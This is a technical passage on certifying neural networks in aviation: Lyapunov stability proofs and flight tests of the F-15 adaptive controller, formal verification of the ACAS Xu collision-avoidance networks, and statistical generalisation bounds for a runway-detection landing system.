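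The F-15 used a variant whose leak is proportional to the size of the error, so the weights do not fade while the aircraft is flying well. It also had limits on the weights. In the proof, such limits correspond to projection, which discards any update that would push a weight out of its allowed interval. Projection preserves the argument as long as $w^*$ lies inside the interval. At the upper limit, for example, $W$ cannot be negative, so blocking a further increase can only help $V$ fall. If the ideal weight lies outside the interval, the blocked update may be the one the aircraft needs.

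### A frozen tail surface

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests with a simulated failure of the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. The flight computer froze it at its trim position (the setting for steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees from it. A pitch command then produced only half the usual pitching moment and also made the aircraft roll. Pulling the stick back made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

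Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is excellent, 3 is still satisfactory and 10 means loss of control. With no failure, both gave a 2 for fine tracking, the task of holding position precisely. With the stabilator frozen, the ratings for the same task were:

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
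|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in both |

The network brought no consistent improvement. It helped in pitch during Pilot A's flight with the −2° failure, where it made the response quicker and cut the unwanted roll by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. But Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections get out of phase with the aircraft's motion and amplify it.

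The pilots were adapting too. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 with the network off, apparently because he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, and that this could change what the network learned. The one-dimensional proof has no equation for the pilot and treats the stick as an outside signal, even though the pilot reacts to what the network does.

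Bosworth and Williams-Hayes looked for the cause of the oscillation by putting the weights recorded in flight into a linear model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The fourth pitch weight contributed most to the odd roll response. A stronger roll weight, −0.5 instead of −0.15, would have offset it, but that weight had barely moved because of a dead zone, a threshold below which learning ignores errors so that the network does not adapt to small ones. The engineers had set the threshold at 120% of the errors seen in simulations of a healthy aircraft. The errors feeding the roll weight stayed below it even while Pilot B was fighting the oscillation, so tracking error could be small while handling was very poor.

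### Delay and redesign

Burken and colleagues identified another cause, a delay of four to five cycles (50 to 62.5 milliseconds) before the network's output reached the flight computer. The delay created tracking errors, which made the weights grow. One of the network's inputs was the output of the conventional feedback. This input usually had the same sign as the learning signal, so its weight tended to grow in only one direction. The growing weight had the same effect as turning up the feedback until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow even faster.

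In the one-dimensional model with $k = 2$, $f = 1$ and $d = 0$, the system is stable for every positive learning rate $g$ if there is no delay. If the network's correction arrives 50 milliseconds late, oscillations grow once $g$ exceeds about 41. The cancellation in the proof fails because the correction acting on the aircraft comes from an old weight, while the update uses the current error. Faster learning tightens the bound in the proof, but it can therefore destabilise a real aircraft.

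For a second round of flights, Burken and colleagues removed the troublesome input, gave each axis a single dead zone, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and revised the yaw controller. They also added a constant leak on the weights, justifying it as a heuristic against overfitting. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average fine-tracking rating was 4 without a network, 5 with the original one and 3 with the redesigned one, though they cautioned that a definitive rating would need more data. In manoeuvres that banked the aircraft from side to side, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without a network to 7 with the redesigned one, whereas the original network had not reduced it.

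The original network performed better against a different failure. Bosworth reports flights in which the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, moved in a way that made the aircraft less stable. At one severe setting, the strength of the pitch control loop could have fallen by only about 18% without the network before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 44% with it. However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a demanding test input. This strengthened the loop further, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The learning rule did not measure these margins and would respond only once oscillations began. This does not contradict the proof, because bounded weights can keep changing indefinitely.

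### Watching the network in flight

The proof needs a value for $D$, and nobody has one for unforeseen damage. Gupta and Schumann noted in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* that engineers must show that the modelling error stays below a threshold across the whole operating range. They built a monitor that estimates during flight how far the network's output can be trusted. It infers a probability distribution for the weights from the training history and computes a band meant to contain the correct output with 95% probability.

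In simulations by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the band started narrow, widened sharply after a canard failure and narrowed again as the network learned. In one of Gupta and Schumann's simulations, where the aircraft was close to its stability limit, the band became very wide while the output went through large oscillations. The band is useful as a warning, but it is a statistical estimate that assumes normally distributed errors, so it cannot provide the worst-case $D$ that the proof requires. Researchers also designed online stability monitors, which use Lyapunov theory to detect unusual behaviour in the network as it learns.

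Protection against a sudden bad command came from simpler devices. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, were most worried about a "hardover", in which the network commands a rapid, sustained movement of a control surface. Their first monitor switched the network off when the aircraft left a set range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In a simulated nose-up hardover, the monitor acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration did not reach the limit.

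They therefore added a second monitor, a "floating limiter", which is a window that moves slowly with the network's command. The command can change quickly inside the window, but if it keeps moving in one direction it reaches the edge. The limiter then holds the command there and stops the network's learning. If the command keeps pressing against the edge for a fraction of a second, the aircraft reverts to its conventional control laws. The limiter kept the peak in the nose-up case to about 2.3 g. It was sometimes too strict, and in a few simulated cases it switched the network off almost immediately. But it works regardless of the network's weights, so the argument that the aircraft was safe to fly did not have to depend on the Lyapunov proof.

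### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the ideal weight $w^*$ is constant, but damage changes it abruptly. If the weight was perfect and damage moves $w^*$ by 1, then $V$ jumps to $1/(2g)$. With $g = 1$ and $d = 0$, the proof allows the tracking error to reach 1 before it dies away. If the aircraft breaks up at an error of 0.8, the long-run guarantee does not rule out a breakup. Lyapunov bounds of this kind concern the error's eventual size, whereas regret bounds, another type of guarantee about learning, limit a learner's total loss over time.

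The equation for $e'$ also assumes that a positive correction from the network pushes the aircraft in the positive direction. If damage reverses the effect of a control, the same update law makes the error worse. The aircraft must be physically able to produce the correction, too. When a control surface reaches its stop, the missing acceleration becomes part of $d$ and can exceed any $D$ chosen beforehand, while the network goes on learning from an error it cannot remove. In the F-15 tests, freezing the stabilator farther from trim left the other surfaces closer to their stops.

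Even when every assumption holds, the proof covers only how closely the aircraft tracks the reference model. An aircraft can track the model closely and still overload its structure or fly into a hillside, so a safety case would need separate arguments for those hazards.

Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* outlines a two-part stability argument. One part shows that the conventional controller is stable as long as the adaptation stays small, and the other shows that the adaptation stays small as long as the conventional controller works properly. A monitor could enforce the limit on adaptation, which would make the argument depend less on the learning rule. However, Rushby noted that the implementation would still not comply with DO-178B, the civil standard for aviation software. Certification was the main obstacle for the whole field. Jacklin's *Closing the Certification Gaps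 in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008) gave it as the reason flight controllers that truly learn had seen no commercial use. As of 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified one for the national airspace.

### Deep networks

The F-15's networks had a single layer of weights, so an error in a weight had a proportional effect on the output. The term $Wf$ in the proof is therefore exact. In a deep network, the weights of one layer multiply the results of another, so the effect is no longer proportional.

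Recent work handles this with an approximation. As *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) explains, the analysis treats the network as if it were linear near its current weights. Let $W$ now stand for the whole list of weight errors. The error that they cause in the network's output is then

$$JW + r.$$

Here $J$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, taken at their current values, and the remainder $r$ grows with the square of the weight error. $J$ takes the place of $f$, and an update law can cancel its term as before. The remainder is added to $d$, so the size of the "approximation error" now depends on the weight error.

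A network with output $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights, illustrates two difficulties. If the ideal weights are $a = b = 1$ and both are currently 0, changing either one alone has no effect on the output. The derivative is therefore zero, an update law based on it changes neither weight, and the whole error is in the remainder. The second difficulty is that $a = 2$ and $b = \tfrac12$ give the same output as $a = b = 1$, as does a continuous range of other pairs, so data cannot determine which pair is right. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* warns that such continuous symmetries can remove the damping of weight errors on which this kind of analysis relies.

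Researchers have nevertheless extended the method to networks with far more than 23 weights. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies it to control with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025) sums the squared weight errors of all the layers in one Lyapunov function. It assumes that ideal weights exist for each layer, along with an approximation error.

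Other methods avoid adapting the whole network at once. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) adjusts one selected layer after a fault and proves that the tracking error ends up within a bound. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) updates only the output layer in real time while a parallel process retrains the hidden layers, and it assumes that the stored data are varied enough to determine the output weights. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) uses an update law with random exploration that fades as learning progresses, and its bounds on the tracking and weight errors hold only with a certain probability.

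*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* calls the existence of a constant, bounded ideal weight a standard assumption in the field. The assumption is reasonable for a network large enough to approximate almost any smooth function. A number for the remaining error is much harder to justify when the network has to approximate the behaviour of an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail.

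## Proving properties of a trained collision-avoidance network

A network that stops learning before it enters service is easier to reason about than the F-15's network, because its weights are known numbers and the whole network is one long formula. Formal verification uses software to prove that the formula's outputs meet a specification for every input in a stated region. Much of the early research applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

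### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu's designers originally computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that the table needed over 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table using less than 3 MB.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two further quantities determine which network to use: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers rounded to one of nine values. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning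 no turn is needed, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 hidden units in six layers. Every hidden unit computes a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The unit is active if $z$ is positive and inactive if $z$ is negative.

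Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have and built a program, also called Reluplex, to check them. The third property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its input region is:

- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- an intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- an intruder heading almost directly towards the drone (a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where $\pi$ is exactly opposite);
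- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder.

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the network must advise a turn. Katz and colleagues checked this on 42 networks, leaving out three that apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least a minute of vertical separation left. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 in just under eight hours, about 11 minutes per network.

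The proof covers every input in this region, so nobody has to argue that what the network learned from its training examples generalises to the rest of the region. The region contains infinitely many inputs, nearly all of them absent from the training data. The proof depends on the trained weights, and holds regardless of the training data, the random seed or how often each kind of encounter occurs. Testing would be a poor substitute, because the region takes up about one forty-millionth of the networks' input space, and 1.5 million encounters drawn uniformly from that space would probably all miss it. However, the proof gives no information about the rest of the input space.

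The eighth property failed. It applies to the network used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds. If the intruder is behind the drone and to its right, and both fly fast in nearly the same direction, the network should advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy between the network and the original table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

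### How a verifier works

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The simplest method is interval propagation, which computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. For example, if $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $2a - 3b + 1$ lies between $-2$ and 3, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 3. If the ranges at the output satisfy the condition, the property holds. This takes little more work than running the network, but the ranges can be far too wide. Consider a network with two identical units:

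$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad x \in [0, 1].$$

The exact answer is $y = 0$. Interval arithmetic gives each unit the range $[0,1]$, so the lower bound on the difference is $0 - 1 = -1$ and the upper bound is $1 - 0 = 1$. The result $[-1, 1]$ is correct but too wide to be useful, because the method does not track that both units receive the same $x$. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

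Linear relaxation keeps this information by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of constants. On $[0,1]$, both units are always active, so each equals $x$ and the method gives the exact output, $x - x = 0$.

A unit is called unstable if it is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. Widening the region to $[-1, 1]$ makes both units unstable. A single straight line can no longer represent the ReLU, but two lines can enclose it:

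$$\frac{x}{2} \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}.$$

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives $y \le \tfrac12$, and by symmetry $y \ge -\tfrac12$. This proves that $y \le 0.6$, which interval propagation cannot do. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, but a slope of 0 would give only $y \le 1$. The best modern verifiers therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

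To prove that $y \le 0.1$, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. If the first unit is inactive, then $x \le 0$, so the second unit is inactive too and $y = 0$. If the first unit is active, then $x \ge 0$, so the second is also active and $y = x - x = 0$. Splitting on the first unit therefore fixes the second as well. Similarly, in real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units fixed all the others.

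Reluplex delays splitting. It treats the weighted sums as linear equations and solves them with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. During the search, a unit's output may temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input. Reluplex repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. For the third property, it made 52,080 splits across the 42 networks.

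### Soundness, completeness and difficulty

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, since it cannot decide whether $y \le 0.6$ in the example above. Splitting until no unstable units remain makes a method complete. A program that tries a million inputs and reports a proof if none fails is unsound.

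Complete verification can require a lot of computation. A network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and a verifier might in principle have to consider them all. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

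The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Let each variable be an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not $x$" as $1 - x$. For a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the expression

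$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. With $n$ clauses, the sum of these expressions reaches $n$ only if every clause is true. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof must also restrict each input to 0 or 1, because a network's inputs can take values such as 0.5. Requiring $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1) = 0$ for each input does this, since between 0 and 1 the expression is zero only at the two ends. Katz and colleagues used a different expression that, as printed, also allows all the values in between. The theorem still holds with the corrected expression, but the error is a small example of Littlewood and Strigini's worry that proofs can contain mistakes.

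NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. Difficulty depends heavily on the size of the input region. For example, Reluplex ran out of time on the seventh property, that one network never advises a strong turn, which covers that network's entire input space. Proofs guided by an understanding of the network can be shorter than proofs by case-splitting, which makes no use of what the network has learned.

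### What the tools can do now

Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that 13 tools competed on 24 sets containing 3,373 problems. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. The time limit averaged about two minutes and twenty seconds per problem.

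That percentage needs careful interpretation because "solved" includes 1,182 problems in which the tool found a counterexample. It proved the property in only 1,982. Nearly a third of all the problems concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the competitors vote on which sets to include in the main track.

The networks range from about a hundred weights to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, has only 18 problems, some of which allow just one pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which belong to the same family as language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. The smallest language models in van der Wal and colleagues' study of random seeds had 14 million weights.

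Many of the properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input must not change the label. Others require that a larger input never produce a smaller output, or that a prediction of an aircraft component's remaining life stay within a given range. One set concerns Lyapunov stability for a simulated quadrotor drone controlled by a network. The condition is similar to the one engineers derived by hand for the F-15, but a program checks it for a network with fixed weights.

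A harder set of problems gives a better idea of the limits. It uses six image classifiers trained with methods designed to make verification easier. Given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems, α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided. One network, a standard classifier of small photographs, labelled 57% of the test images correctly. The tool could prove for only 35% of the test images that the label was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 8/255.

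Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. These counts begin to fill in the record of false proofs that Littlewood and Strigini found missing, although they also include other errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a claim that none exists usually means trusting the tool. Ladner and colleagues therefore want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

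### Proofs that fail because of rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round each result, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A network performs thousands or millions of such operations, and different software libraries perform them in different orders.

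Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to defeat a complete verifier on two image classifiers. They started with an image for which the verifier had proved robustness and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different label, and added random perturbations of about two ten-millionths until rounding errors changed the label. They tested 32 images per classifier with five ways of computing the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The success rate depended heavily on the software. With one fast method of computing the layers, they succeeded for 25 of the 32 colour photographs.

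Jia and Rinard chose these images to lie at the very edge of what the verifier would accept. An aircraft is unlikely to meet such an input by accident, so the result matters most where someone might search for one deliberately. They argue that leaving a margin, for example by proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, is not a sound fix because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is smaller than the margin. A verifier based on linear relaxation did not certify any of the darkened images, apparently because its looser bounds left enough slack, but they also got a false certification from it by constructing a network for that purpose.

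A sounder remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its ranges also cover the rounding errors. The proof then holds only for a particular way of computing the network, and a faster library or a different chip can invalidate it. Another sounder remedy is to restrict weights and activations to coarse steps, so that rounding errors can be removed exactly. Reluplex instead measured its accumulated error periodically and restarted from the original equations when the error grew too large, which Katz and colleagues acknowledged does not guarantee soundness. In 2026 PyRAT's developers claimed that their tool, which came third in the competition, is sound under rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. A safety case that cites a proof should therefore name the software and hardware that will run the network.

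### Verified advisories, unsafe encounters

The third property has a more serious limitation, which is that it does not cover what the network advised earlier. At a distance of 1,800 feet and a closing speed of 1,940 feet per second, the aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet in that time, so the advice to turn is correct but may come far too late.

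These properties are called open-loop because they concern a single run of the network. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, which depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves in response. Katz and colleagues left closed-loop analysis to future work. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined it under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

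They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. From each collision, the program stepped back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have given the required advisory, until the aircraft were out of range or no earlier states remained. If the program reached a state in which the aircraft were out of range, they replayed the encounter from there without rounding.

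It usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks allowed a near collision. In one, a fast intruder approached from behind while the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned the drone back into it. A system like this can reduce total collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

Random simulation also found some unsafe encounters, but missed whole classes of them. It produced an average of 17 near collisions in 1.5 million encounters where both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only about seven in 150 million where their altitudes were converging. The drone flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those seven, while the backward search found a near collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

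Bak and Tran also proved in 32 minutes that, for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs has no near collisions at its one-second checks. They suggest building the rounding into the product, so that the proof applies to the system that flies. The verifier then only has to run the network on a finite list of inputs, so the method works for a network of any size or type. Rounding slightly reduces performance, and the method is practical only with few inputs, because the number of grid cells multiplies with each added input. A separate competition, which Sasaki (2026) describes as complementary to VNN-COMP, now covers closed-loop problems.

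### When nobody can write the property down

Engineers can at least state what they want from ACAS Xu, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an input region can correspond directly to part of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. They can still get a property wrong. The second of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, and Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

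For images, the input region is hard to specify because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Researchers instead start from a labelled photograph and allow each pixel to change slightly. A photograph taken one step to the left would usually fall outside that region, although it shows the same pedestrian. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses real camera movements instead, but these are around a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set describes the region with a second network, which generates pictures of a car ahead from its distance and four other numbers. The verifier then has only five inputs, but the guarantee covers only pictures that the second network can generate.

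Language adds a further difficulty, because replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning or leave it unchanged. The sentence classifiers in the competition receive each sentence as a list of 30 numbers produced by a language model. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. To build a region, the researchers altered such a question in ways meant to preserve its meaning and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The tool then proves that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. However, the box may leave out other ways of asking the question and may include sentences that mean something else. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

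These classifiers have only two possible outputs, so the output condition is easy to state. A medical chatbot writes whole answers, so a verifier would need a precise condition that separates harmful advice from sound advice in any answer. Doctors can often tell the difference, but nobody has expressed that judgement as a formula.

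## Statistical guarantees for a runway detector

Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixel values, so a verifier cannot prove that a network finds every runway. But people can recognise runways in photographs, so developers can measure a network's error rate on a sample of labelled images. They can then use statistical learning theory to bound how far that rate may be from the true error rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autopilots, built this kind of average-case guarantee into a development process they call learning assurance. EASA described their first joint report, published in 2020, as a major step towards defining that process.

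### The landing system

The report's example was a system that guides small aircraft to a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera, and it works by day, in clear weather, on hard-surface runways. One network finds the part of the camera image that contains the runway. A second network uses that part to estimate six numbers describing the runway's shape in the image, such as the position of its near edge. A fixed formula converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, and a filter smooths the results over time.

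If the system gives wrong guidance without a warning, Balduzzi and colleagues class the failure as major when a pilot is flying, since a pilot who can see the runway should notice. In an autonomous aircraft, they class it as catastrophic because the aircraft could fly into the ground. They tested the system on two flights in Florida in March 2021. On the first, it temporarily stopped giving guidance during two approaches. On the second, its guidance was slightly inaccurate because the runway database contained wrong data.

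### Where the bounds fit in

Aviation engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through verification. EASA and Daedalean added steps for learning, which turned the V into a W. Developers first collect and label images that match the requirements. They choose the error measures and candidate architectures, train the candidates, and evaluate the chosen network on test images not used in training or selection. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware and check it again. Finally, they check independently that the data were suitable and that the team used them properly. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report on work completed in 2021, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) stress that the performance guarantees must still hold once the network runs on the aircraft's hardware.

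A generalisation bound links the data to the claim about performance in use. It gives a margin $\varepsilon$ between the true error rate $R$ and the measured rate $\hat R$ that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Developers can obtain this margin from a held-out set (images kept out of training) or from the training data and some measure of the network's complexity.

### One fixed network

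Suppose that training has finished and the developers draw $n$ new images independently from the conditions of use. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the network gets image $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Each $Z_i$ has mean $R$, and their average is $\hat R$. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\hat R - R \ge \varepsilon] \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{s\sum_i (Z_i - R)}\Big].$$

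Because the images are independent, the expectation is a product of $n$ factors, one per image. A lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding shows that each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. The right-hand side is then at most $e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$, which is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

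Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

To know the error rate to within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with 99% confidence, developers therefore need $\ln(200)/0.0002 \approx 26{,}500$ independent images. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this number. Because the bound holds for any error rate, it requires more images than necessary when the detector makes no errors. By the 3/n rule, 26,500 images without an error give an upper bound of about 0.011% on the error rate at 95% confidence.

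This is a black-box argument, so it would work equally well for a human spotter. It also needs no assumption about how training works, which is a great advantage.

### Choosing among many networks

Hoeffding's inequality requires that the network be fixed before the images are sampled. It does not apply to the training images, because training fits the weights to them. A network that memorised its training set would have $\hat R = 0$ on those images, whatever its true error rate.

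The simplest repair is the union bound. Suppose that the developers have $M$ candidate networks and pick one after seeing all their scores on the same images. The probability that at least one score is misleading is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The required number of images becomes

$$n = \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 candidates, the held-out set needs about 49,500 images, less than twice as many as for one network. Developers can therefore compare a modest number of finished networks on the same set if they keep count of how many they test. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control the process carefully.

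Training, however, searches among all the networks the architecture can represent. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln M$ is about 22 million. With a million training images, the union bound gives $\varepsilon \approx 3.3$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's bound counts the distinct ways in which networks of a given architecture can label a set of images as "runway" or "no runway", rather than counting weight settings, many of which give the same answers. The architecture's VC dimension, $d$, is the size of the largest set of images that it can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. For $2n \ge d$, the number of ways it can label $2n$ images is at most $(2en/d)^d$, which eventually grows much more slowly than $2^{2n}$.

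The proof imagines a second sample of $n$ images. If a network's training error is far from its true error, it is probably also far from its error on this second sample. Only the labellings of the $2n$ images then matter, and a union bound over them gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every network of that architecture at once,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(d\,\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

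The VC dimension $d$ of a deep ReLU network is usually larger than its number of weights. Even with $d$ equal to a million, a million training images give an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.7, slightly worse than the value from the crude count of weight settings. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take about 1.3 trillion images. A camera recording six frames a second would need more than 6,000 years to collect them, even if every frame were independent.

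### Networks that can memorise

Better constants would not help much, as an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) shows. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they gave random labels to 50,000 small photographs from ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned all of these labels, but was right on only about 10% of new photographs, no better than guessing. When they trained the same architecture on the true labels, it again made no training errors, but was right on 86% to 89% of new photographs, depending on which standard measures against overfitting, if any, they used.

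Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of images must give the same $\varepsilon$ in both cases. The random labels produced a gap of about 90 percentage points, so $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.9 or more, which is too large to certify the useful network. A better bound must depend on something that differs between the two cases, such as the labels or the trained weights.

Uniform convergence means that, on nearly every sample, every network in some set has a sample error close to its true error. The VC bound is one such guarantee. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that uniform convergence can fail to explain generalisation even when the set contains only the networks that training is likely to return on real data.

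A small linear model shows how their argument works. Each input consists of its correct label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, followed by a million random numbers that form a noise vector $z$ with a squared length of about 200. The weights start at zero, and training takes one step on 100 examples. This sets the weight on the label to 100 and the weights on the noise to $\sum_i y_i z_i$. On a new input, the label contributes 100 in favour of the right answer and the noise typically changes this by only about 2, so the model is almost never wrong.

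Suppose the sign of the noise is reversed in each of the 100 training examples. The noise weights contain a copy of each original $z_j$, so the reversed noise contributes about $-200$, the total is about $-100$, and the model gets all 100 examples wrong. Noise and its mirror image are equally likely, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. For almost every sample, training on the mirrored version therefore yields a model with a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on the original sample. Any set of models that includes what training typically returns must then have an $\varepsilon$ close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a wide neural network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres.

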